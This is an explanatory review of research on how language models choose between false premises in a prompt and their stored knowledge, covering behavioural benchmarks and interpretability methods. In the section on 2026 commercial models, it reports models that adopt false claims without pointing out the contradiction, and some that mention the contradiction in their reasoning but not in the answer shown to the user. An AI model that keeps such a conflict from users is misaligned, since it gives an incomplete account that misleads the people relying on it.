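# How Language Models Choose Between Counterfactual Premises and Stored Knowledge

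## What it means for a prompt to contradict a model's knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights so that it predicts the next word in a very large body of writing, and the weights come to encode facts that recur in that writing. For example, most models continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest". These encoded facts are the model's stored knowledge, which papers also call parametric knowledge or memory. The model also draws on the context, which is everything in the prompt that it can read when it answers. The context usually agrees with the stored knowledge or adds to it. A counterfactual premise is a statement in the prompt that contradicts the stored knowledge and is followed by a question that depends on it. The model then has two candidate answers, the stored answer from training and the stated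 answer from the prompt.

A premise is "counterfactual" here if it contradicts what the model has stored in its weights, which may itself be wrong. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a prompt that reports Spain's win is true but contradicts a model trained on older data. A user would want the model to follow the prompt in that case, but to rely on its stored knowledge if an attacker had inserted false text into the prompt. Neither source should always take priority, and researchers have mostly studied which one models do follow and the internal mechanisms involved.

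### Repeating a premise and reasoning from it

Much of the research uses prompts like this one from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023): "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The stored answer is Warsaw and the stated answer is London. A model can give the stated answer by copying "London" from the prompt, so this is a test of repetition. The model can pass it without inferring anything else that would be true if London were Poland's capital.

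*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) includes the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The premise does not mention the Eiffel Tower, so to reach "Italy" by reasoning, a model has to recall from stored knowledge that the tower stands in Paris, then place Paris in Italy, which contradicts stored knowledge. The paper calls the first step selective retrieval and the second contextual override. A model that disregarded all its stored knowledge would lose the link between the tower and Paris, while one that relied only on stored knowledge would answer "France". This is an inference test because the model must combine the premise with another fact or rule.

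Because "Italy" also appears in the prompt, a model that simply copied the only country name there would get this question right. Varying the premise can reveal such copying. If the prompt instead moves New York to Canada, the Eiffel Tower should stay in France, but a copying model will answer "Canada". Yamin and colleagues also ask what language people would speak in Paris if Paris were in Spain, where the answer, Spanish, does not appear in the prompt. That variant is easier in another respect, because the premise and the question both name Paris. In the Eiffel Tower question, the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can apply the premise. Consistently correct answers across these variants are therefore much better evidence of reasoning than a single correct "Italy".

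Most studies of internal mechanisms use repetition tests, so their findings may not carry over to inference.

### True, fictional and false premises

When a premise is true, such as "heavy rain causes flooding", the prompt and the model's stored knowledge give the same answer. The model's answer therefore doesn't show which source it used, but true premises are useful as controls.

Fictional premises concern invented things. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gave the model Llama-2 7B puzzles of the form "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus", and asked whether Max is bright. A set of category statements like this is called an ontology. Dutta and colleagues chose invented categories because the model has no stored facts about them for the premises to contradict, and they wanted to study reasoning from context with as little interference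 from memory as possible. A false ontology has the same logical form but uses real things, as in "vertebrates are carnivores". The deduction is no harder logically, but the model has to override what it has stored, so good results on lempuses do not show that it can reason from a false premise about vertebrates.

The boundary between fictional and false premises is not sharp, and it depends on the model. Yamin and colleagues use the premise that heavy rain causes a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables. No model has a stored fact about Timmy, but a model probably has a weak expectation that rain doesn't affect children this way. A premise can also be false without contradicting a model's knowledge, because the model never learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by asking models about facts with no conflicting statement in the prompt. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models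 up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the book authors they were asked about, so they had no stored answer to override when they accepted a false author. (GPT-2 and Pythia are older open model families.) Capitals are a fairer test because models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of them. The Poland prompt therefore sets up a real conflict for most models.

The wording of the premise also matters, so a rate of "following the context" means little unless the prompt format is reported with it. The Poland prompt is a one-sentence substitution that asserts the falsehood without indicating how to treat it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task ambiguous, and "Warsaw" is a defensible reply to someone who has made a mistake. An explicit "if" or "suppose" removes most of that ambiguity, because the question is then about the hypothesis and "France"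 is an error. A third format surrounds the false claim with a fluent passage that elaborates on it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the stated answer rose in all 31 models they tested, with a median increase of 0.19 and a range from 0.01 to 0.57.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,560 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma-3-4B), and each layer reads the vector at a token and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total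 the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and writes to it. If $x^l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Pythia-1.4B has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns each earlier token a weight, which determines where it reads from. Separately, it transforms what it reads before adding the result to the current token's vector. The MLP part (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token's vector independently.

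After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. In the Poland prompt, the outcome of the conflict depends on whether "London" or "Warsaw" has the higher logit at the last token.

In this design, information flows only forward through the text. The first "Poland" in the prompt therefore cannot carry information about London, which comes later, but the second one, in the question, can. The final vector is a sum, so researchers can split a logit into the contributions of individual heads and MLP layers.

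### Recalling Warsaw, copying London

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J complete prompts like this. They blocked parts of the computation and measured how much the answer degraded. They concluded that the early MLP layers first add many things associated with Poland, presumably including Warsaw, to the vector at "Poland". Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "capital of", to the last token. Attention heads in the upper layers then use that relation to extract the matching attribute from the "Poland" vector. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest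 of the sentence lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, which fits the proposed order. The account has exceptions, since they observed the extraction step in about 70% of predictions.

The standard view is now that MLP layers store a model's knowledge, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites a long line of experiments, including successful edits of individual facts, as strong evidence for it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the usual picture of an MLP layer as a key–value memory. In this picture, the first of the layer's two weight matrices detects patterns in the incoming vector (the keys), and the second writes the associated information back (the values).

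Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that the GPT and LLaMA families fit this view, but that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did. Their tests conflicted at first because one method of cutting off those attention layers barely changed the result, and they settled the matter with a harsher intervention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also describes a messier extraction step, in which some heads extract attributes of the subject regardless of the question, and others respond to the relation and promote many possible answers without favouring the right one. In the Poland prompt, a head of the second kind would promote "London" along with other capitals even if there were no premise to copy it from.

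The best-understood mechanism for copying is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, prefix matching (the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one) and copying (it raises the logit of the token it attends to). The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. In the text "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", the first head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector at "London" records that "is" came before it. At the final "is", the induction head attends to "London", whose record matches, and raises that token's logit. None of these steps depends on what London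 or Poland are.

The question-and-answer version of the prompt does not quite fit this rule, because the model has to answer after "A:" and no earlier "A:" stands in front of "London". Copying "London" needs a looser match, on something like "capital of Poland". Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models do this kind of fuzzy matching, but their evidence is causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) use a format that fits the literal rule exactly and makes literal copying about as easy as it can be: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They describe recall and copying as running at the same time and competing over the final logits, and this framing has shaped much of the work since.

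To answer the Eiffel Tower question, the model has to recall the tower's city, Paris, from stored knowledge and then take that city's country from the premise. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested Gemma-3-4B on two-step questions that need only stored knowledge, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They replaced the part of the "Dallas" vector that encodes Texas with the equivalent for California. Across 40 such pairs of cities, the model then gave the new state's capital 92% of the time, as in Sacramento instead of Austin. So the model does compute an intermediate step that later steps use, and an override could in principle act on such a step. But the test used only questions the model could already answer, and it had answered only 25 of 46 correctly. Most of its errors stopped at the state, so a small model could fail the Eiffel Tower question for reasons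 other than the false premise.

### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the vector at a middle layer, as if the model stopped there. For the last token of the Poland prompt, it shows whether "London" or "Warsaw" is ahead at each layer. The method takes little compute, but it assumes that middle layers encode words the way the last layer does, and Ortu and colleagues warn that it can mislead in early layers. A readable word may also play no part in the answer. In the Dallas experiment, "Texas" was also readable at the last token, but swapping it for another state there made the model answer with that state's capital in at most 8% of cases.

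Attribution of logits to heads applies the same output step to a single head's contribution. If $o_h$ is what head $h$ adds at the last token, and $u$ is a word's row in the unembedding matrix, the head's direct push towards London is

$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}).$$

A positive value means the head favours the stated answer, and a negative value means it favours the stored one. The measure does not include the head's indirect effect through later layers.

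In ablation, researchers remove a component's output and check whether the answer changes. They either set the output to zero or replace it with its average over other prompts; Dutta and colleagues used averages because zeros disrupted the whole computation. Other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small effect does not prove that the component did not contribute to the original answer.

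Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another. Zahedi and colleagues took a prompt asking for the capital of Russia and replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" from the same prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when they swapped the vector at any layer up to 21, and "Moscow" from layer 22 on, by which point the information needed for the answer had already passed to later tokens. The same method can locate a premise inside the model. Researchers can run the Poland prompt once with London and once with Madrid, copy a vector from the Madrid run into the London run, and check whether the answer changes to Madrid.

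Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to shift the model's answer in a particular direction. A common method uses the difference between two prompts' activations as the vector, giving $h' = h + \alpha(h_a - h_b)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. If the model followed the context on prompt $a$ and answered from memory on prompt $b$, adding this vector should favour the context.

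Patching a whole vector carries over everything it encodes, so a researcher can't use it to change only, say, the country that Paris is in. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which makes the swap more selective. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as learning an invertible transformation of the vector, after which separate groups of coordinates stand for separate variables. A researcher can then exchange one group between two runs, transform back, and let the model continue. A successful exchange does not settle what the subspace encodes. The 2023 paper reports a subspace that matched lexical entailment (whether one word implies another) perfectly, but closer inspection showed that it broke down into representations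 of which words were present.

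## Behavioural tests: repeating a false premise

The most direct way to study the Poland prompt is to give many versions of it to many models and count how often each one answers "London". The first such counts differed sharply. Models often gave their stored answers in a 2021 study, but nearly always followed the false text in a 2023 study. Both the models and the way researchers wrote the false text had changed by then, and the change in the text turned out to affect the results a great deal.

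### From swapped names to fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the method behind much of this work. They took questions from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs search queries with passages containing the answers, and replaced the answer in each passage with another name. One passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked who the US fought in the First World War. Researchers now use a dataset made this way under the name NQ-Swap. To score a model, Longpre and colleagues computed a memorization ratio,

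$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out any third answer, and third answers were common. In T5, an early Google model family, it rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. But that was on questions used to fine-tune the models, or on questions with the same answers. One of their models had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions and only 1.5% on questions with new answers, so much of the stubbornness may have come from the fine-tuning.

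Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names were too easy to reject. A swap can produce a sentence like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where everything but the name still describes Washington. They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages arguing for the false answer. Given only two such passages, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had one of 8.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. With one such passage and one that supported the stored answer, the ratios were 43.0% and 65.4%. The order of the two passages also affected most models' answers. Llama-2 7B kept its stored answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

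*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) introduces a dataset called ParaConflict. Each fact appears in a prompt with no conflict, a prompt with one false sentence ("The name of the capital city of France is Beijing") and a prompt with a false passage, which in this example goes on to praise Beijing as the heart of France. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Llama-3 8B gave the true answer 78.7% of the time without a conflict, 11.0% after the false sentence and 0.4% after the passage. On NQ-Swap, the same model gave the answer stated in its context only 18.5% of the time. How readily Llama-3 follows its context therefore varies too much between tests for a single figure to describe it.

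### How the largest study scored its answers

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far the capitals study by Yu and colleagues generalises. Besides Pythia and GPT-2, their 31 models include two recent families, Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3, with up to 32 billion parameters. For most of the recent models, they included both the base version, trained only to predict text, and post-trained versions, trained further to follow instructions or to reason. They took the facts from ParaConflict and paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 47,299 prompts about capitals. Five other relations, such as athletes' sports and company founders, have 193 to 532 prompts each.

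They classified answers in two ways. The generative classifier lets the model write up to ten tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and searches the output for either city. The log-probability classifier doesn't let the model write anything. It compares the two candidates directly:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{\text{Warsaw},\, \text{London}\}} \log P(y \mid \text{prompt}).$$

If a model would have written "Kraków", the first method counts its answer as neither stored nor stated, but the second has to count it as "Warsaw" or "London". The correlation between the two methods is 0.98 for how often models give the stored answer but only 0.73 for how often they give the stated answer, mainly because of third answers like "Kraków".

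Neither classifier shows whether a model that answers "London" had stored the fact about Warsaw, so the results need to be compared with how often the models recall facts without a conflicting premise. Averaged over the six relations, that recall rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and the best Ministral-3 base model reached 78%. The line between stored and missing facts isn't always clear, though. Even models that never produced the right author chose the right name over a random one at least half the time when given only those two options. Fouilhé and colleagues interpret this as a trace of stored knowledge, although guessing would also give 50%.

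### Size, familiarity and post-training

The table gives their results for each relation. The size column gives the rank correlation between parameter count and the rate of stored answers across all 31 models. The last two columns give the change in that rate, in percentage points, from base to post-trained models.

| Relation | Mean rate of stored answers | Correlation with size | Qwen3 post-training | Ministral-3 Instruct |
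|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capital | 30% | +0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 |
| Official language | 58% | +0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 |
| Book author | 18% | +0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | +0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 |
| Company founder | 7% | +0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 |
| All | 24% | +0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 |

Larger models gave the stored answer more often, with a pooled correlation of +0.53. They may resist false statements better, but they also know more, which probably explains some of the effect. The correlation is highest for book authors and company founders, which small models mostly did not know, and lowest for capitals and official languages, which most models knew. The rest of the size effect is inconsistent across models. In the forced choice between two capitals, Pythia-2.8B picked the one stated in the premise 29% of the time, and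 the much larger Pythia-12B picked it 51% of the time.

Yu and colleagues had also argued that models should give the stored answer more often for countries that appear often in training data. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country appears by counting its name in a mixture of web, Wikipedia and news text. In Pythia-12B, the rate of stored answers rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to 75% for the most common tenth. By their criterion (a correlation of at least 0.3 and a gap of at least 5 points between the top and bottom tenths), 17 of the 31 models showed the expected pattern, and 7 more showed a weaker form of it. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, did not show it, with rates of 11% for the rarest tenth and 9% for the most common.

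One explanation they offer is that Qwen3 trained on so much text, a reported 36 trillion tokens against Pythia's 300 billion, that it firmly stored facts about even rarely mentioned countries. But the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were trained on the same amount of text and do show the pattern, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The other possibility is that general word counts are a poor guide to what was in Qwen3's training text.

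On average, post-training lowered the rate of stored answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the Ministral-3 versions trained for reasoning, but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. The effect sometimes reversed between sizes of the same model. On book authors, post-training lowered the rate by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7.2 in Qwen3-14B. Fouilhé and colleagues also gave every model the same raw text, without the chat format that post-trained models expect, and did not let reasoning models reason before answering. This keeps the comparison fair in one sense, but the results may be a poor guide to how these models behave in ordinary use.

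### Wording, passages and filler

The wording of the question had the largest effect in the study. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and tried five ways of asking for the capital. With "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer 0.0% of the time across 2,000 prompts about different countries. With "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the stored answer 95.0% of the time. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The rate changed by only 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models, and larger Pythia models were more sensitive to the wording than smaller ones. "Of course" may suggest that a commonly known fact will follow, but the study did not establish which features of the wording cause the change. The result also weakens the finding about familiar countries, which rests on the question-and-answer wording, because Qwen3-14B gave so few stored answers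 with that wording that the rate had little room to vary.

ParaConflict's fluent passages made stated answers more common in every model. The effect was largest in the base version of Qwen3-8B, where the rate rose from 39% to 97%. The Ministral-3 Instruct models were the most resistant and still gave the stored answer, or some third one, about a quarter of the time. The passages' coherence, which Xie and colleagues credited, may explain the effect, but the passages also differ from the single sentences in other ways. The one about France names Beijing three times and is followed by a differently worded question. Repetition alone has a strong effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues wrote the false sentence twice, every Pythia model chose the stated answer 85% to 97% of the time. They did not run this test on the other model families, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from coherence.

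Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of stated answers from 29% to 93%, about as much as a supporting passage would. In other model families the filler often lowered the rate, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. When the same filler came before the false sentence, leaving that sentence right next to the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the stated answer only 41% of the time. If the model were simply copying the most recent match, moving the sentence closer to the question should have raised the rate.

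A test with negation gives better evidence of copying, at least in small models. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which no longer contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Pythia-160M still preferred the named city 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the original statement. In Pythia-12B, the rate fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model apparently favoured the city mentioned in the prompt whether or not the statement was negated.

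### Commercial models in 2026

Log-probabilities are harder to use in tests of commercial models, but researchers can vary the instructions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer stated in that sentence 98% to 99% of the time. Without the false sentence, these models answered 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to override. In a version of the prompt that quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model switched to the false one 98% of the time, whether or not its earlier answer had been right.

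GPT-5.5 and Claude adopted the false answer less often when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. The rate was then about 85% overall, about 71% for the most popular subjects and 95% for the most obscure. Familiarity with a subject therefore does affect these models, but a single false sentence is enough to hide the effect.

A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the same three models followed the false sentence 6% to 12% of the time. The two open-weight models complied less well. Llama 4 Maverick still followed the false sentence 51% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 71%. When told to use only the document, all five models did so every time.

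That success may depend on how weak the false text is. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, also told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, but gave it whole passages. The model's accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible false claim and 33.7% when the false claim was plausible. For example, a plausible false claim is that the pull of Mars caused the grooves on its moon Phobos, and an implausible one is that a dance party caused them. The questions came from datasets where more than one answer is defensible, so GPT-5.2 may have held these beliefs less firmly than its belief about the capital of Poland.

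Conflicts did little harm when the task was just to copy a sentence from the passage. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for models that turn data into prose. Their texts scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data were false, although the gap was three to four times larger when a different model judged the texts.

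Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, compared news events from before and after the models' training data ended. They told each model to consult both a passage and its own knowledge and, if the two disagreed, to give the answer it believed. GPT-5.1 adopted the passage's false answer 42.7% of the time for the earlier events and 92.0% for the later ones, where it could rarely answer correctly unaided. In a second prompt, they told the models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. On the earlier events, this raised the rate to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. The check did not cause the increase, since on a later set of questions, giving the passage priority without any check raised the rate, and adding the check brought it back down.

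In all these tests, a model may detect the conflict and still give the stated answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that each model reliably answered correctly when the prompt contained no false claim. With the false claim included, the models mostly adopted the false answer, except on FaithEval, a dataset with blatantly false claims. Only about a third of all responses pointed out the contradiction. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. On more realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

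### Why the same answer can have different causes

The choice between "London" and "Warsaw" depends only on the difference between their logits. If filler text makes "London" more likely, it may have strengthened the copying of "London" or weakened the recall of "Warsaw", with the same output either way. A model might also recall "Warsaw" at full strength, detect the contradiction and still output "London" because the prompt looks like a reading exercise. Behavioural tests can show which conditions affect the answer, such as wording and repetition, but they can't separate these causes.

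Behavioural tests can still count against some explanations. In the prompt "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the last few words match the false sentence exactly, which is the easiest case for an induction head to copy. The question-and-answer version has no such match before the answer. If literal copying decided the outcome, Qwen3-14B should have produced "London" more often with the first prompt, but it did so less often. Induction heads may still have been active there, but something else in the model outweighed them.

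## Behavioural tests: drawing conclusions from a false premise

A model that repeats a false premise may still be unable to work out what else would follow from it. Researchers test this with logic puzzles, sentence completions, arithmetic and causal questions, and models do much better on some of these than on others.

### Proofs about cats and wumpuses

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a program that generates logic puzzles with their proofs. The program first builds an ontology, here a chain of 3 to 10 categories, each a subtype of the next, and gives some of the categories properties. It then places an individual in one category and moves up the chain, with each move forming one step of the proof. Finally, it turns the statements into English. Dutta and colleagues later used PrOntoQA for their circuit analysis.

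The program builds true ontologies by sampling from three hand-written sets of real categories. It builds false ones by arranging real category names at random, which very likely produces false statements like "All mammals are cats". Fictional ontologies use invented names such as "wumpus".

One puzzle from a true ontology states that each cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, among other things. It then asks whether it is true that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The proof goes as follows:

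1. Fae is a cat.
2. Cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore.
3. No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. The answer is "true".

Every step applies the same rule, modus ponens:

$$\frac{f(a) \qquad \forall x\,(f(x) \rightarrow g(x))}{g(a)}$$

The rule is just as valid in a false ontology, where "Fae is a mammal" and "All mammals are cats" imply "Fae is a cat".

Saparov and He added a distractor sentence to the premises that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate" when the question is about vertebrates. They found that without this sentence, InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, could answer almost perfectly without a proof. The property in the question appeared exactly once in the premises, so the model only had to check whether that sentence contained "not".

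Each model was given eight solved puzzles before the test puzzle, and was scored on its written proof as well as its final answer. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. It did slightly worse with false ontologies than with fictional ones, and much better with true ones. With true ontologies, its accuracy did not fall when the proofs grew from three steps to five, apparently because it could skip steps by recalling the facts. On five-step fictional puzzles with the premises in reverse order, it produced a correct proof only 54.5% of the time.

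InstructGPT did much better on puzzles with true premises than on fictional ones, and only slightly worse on puzzles with false premises. Most of its mistakes were unrelated to whether the premises matched its stored knowledge. In one fictional puzzle, it correctly worked out that Alex was a dumpus, and then needed the premise that no dumpus is hot. It used "Dumpuses are vumpuses" instead, which was a valid step but didn't lead to the answer, and it never returned to the question.

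This is encouraging, but the format made the false premises easy to follow. When a model writes out a proof, each step is close to a repetition test, because the model only has to find the sentence about the current category and copy the next category from it. The eight solved puzzles also showed the model that it should take the premises as given.

### Following a word instead of the premise

A model can sometimes reach the right answer easily without reasoning, even when that answer is not in the prompt. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tested five models on passages like "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities they gave to "cabbages" and "fish". GPT-3 preferred the answer that fitted the premise in 71.3% of more than 10,000 generated items. It preferred the same answer in 14.7% of items when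 the first sentence was removed, and in 2.5% when the passage opened with a true statement instead ("Because cats are carnivores").

GPT-3 could not have copied "cabbages", but the word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely whatever the rest of the sentence means. To test for this effect, a follow-up test kept the "if" sentence and began the next one with "In reality", which made "fish" correct again. A model that understood the passage should have switched back to "fish". GPT-2 hardly did, and its preference for "cabbages" and its equivalents fell only from 53.7% to 51.9%. The three models from the BERT family (older models that fill in missing words) also changed little, and BERT itself moved in the wrong direction. GPT-3's rate fell clearly, to 28.0%, but was still almost twice its rate with no premise. On a smaller set of items from a psychology experiment, GPT-3's rate fell only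 from 68.8% to 56.2%.

So most of the apparent reasoning came from word association, though GPT-3 was a partial exception. A good inference test therefore needs a control in which the same words appear but the premise no longer applies.

Li, Yu and Ettinger also found that the models followed the premise more strongly when their stored preference was stronger. In repetition tests, by contrast, many models held on to familiar facts more than obscure ones. Li, Yu and Ettinger suggest, but did not test, that a fact that is common in the training data has probably also appeared often in hypothetical sentences, which would make completions of such sentences easier to produce from memory.

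### Familiar tasks under altered rules

A premise can also conflict with a procedure. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten. When adding 25 and 38, for example, 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so the 4 is written down, the 1 is carried, and the answer is 64. A model that used ordinary arithmetic would answer 63. Neither number appears in the question, so word association is little help in choosing between them.

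A model might answer wrongly only because it does not know what base 9 is. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore checked separately whether it could say which number follows another in each base (in base 9, 10 comes straight after 8). *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarises their finding across several such tasks as a consistent and substantial drop in performance, even though the models understood the instructions.

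Unlike the Poland prompt, these tasks contain nothing false, since base 9 is a valid way to write numbers. They show that a model can represent a rule correctly and still revert to the more practised one when it has to apply the rule several times. Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested models from 2023, so the size of the drop is only of historical interest.

### Causal questions for GPT-4o and GPT-5

PrOntoQA supplies every fact a model needs. Yamin and colleagues wanted tests in which the model also has to bring in a fact of its own, as with the Eiffel Tower. They told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event would cause a further one. The model could answer only yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. They used four kinds of premise:

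| Premise and stored knowledge | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise reinforces it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| Premise adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Premise contradicts it | Excessive rain causes desert expansion | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
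| Premise is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

GPT-4o still performed poorly when the premise contradicted its knowledge, even when asked to think step by step. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, was also near chance. Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples, which raised its accuracy to about 90% for premises that added information but improved it only marginally for contradictory ones.

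Yamin and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail. It can ignore the premise, as when it answers "France" to the Eiffel Tower question, or apply the premise to a question it doesn't affect, as when it answers "Canada" to the New York version. Fixing one failure can cause the other. When they fine-tuned their own small transformers on counterfactual questions, the models learned to rely on the premise even when it was irrelevant. Fine-tuning also made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate on questions where the premise was irrelevant.

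GPT-4o and GPT-5 mostly avoided over-applying the premise, but the test for this was easy. A premise about fatty food shares no words with a question about rain and flooding, so models can readily ignore it. The New York premise is closer to the question and would be a harder test.

The result near 50% is also hard to interpret, because it could come from random guessing or from a model that followed the premise on half the items and its stored knowledge on the other half. Yamin and colleagues report that the answers switched between the premise and stored knowledge, which favours the second explanation. They suspect that developers' training for factual accuracy makes models less likely to accept false premises, though they did not test this in GPT-4o or GPT-5.

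### How far a premise should spread

A more basic problem with the cactus question is that "no" may be a reasonable answer. The intended reasoning is presumably that rain expands deserts, cacti grow in deserts, and so rain promotes cactus growth. But someone could accept that rain expands deserts and still hold that heavy rain rots cacti. The premise conflicts with a group of connected facts about rain, deserts and plants, and the prompt does not specify which of them to give up.

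A standard philosophical answer to this problem, associated with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, is to imagine the situation that differs from reality as little as the premise allows. This works well for the Eiffel Tower, where one can move Paris to Italy and leave the tower in Paris, although an Italian Paris might never have built it. For the cactus, it is unclear whether altering how rain affects cacti is a smaller change than making deserts unsuitable for them.

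The way Yamin and colleagues made their items adds to the doubt. They had a language model generate chains of events, with one prompt asking for an effect that was "the opposite of what it should be", such as obesity causing weight loss. The model then continued the chain, so the expected answer is only as reliable as the links it generated. Some of the apparent failures on contradictory premises may be sensible answers to questions with no single correct answer, and the accuracy figures do not show how many.

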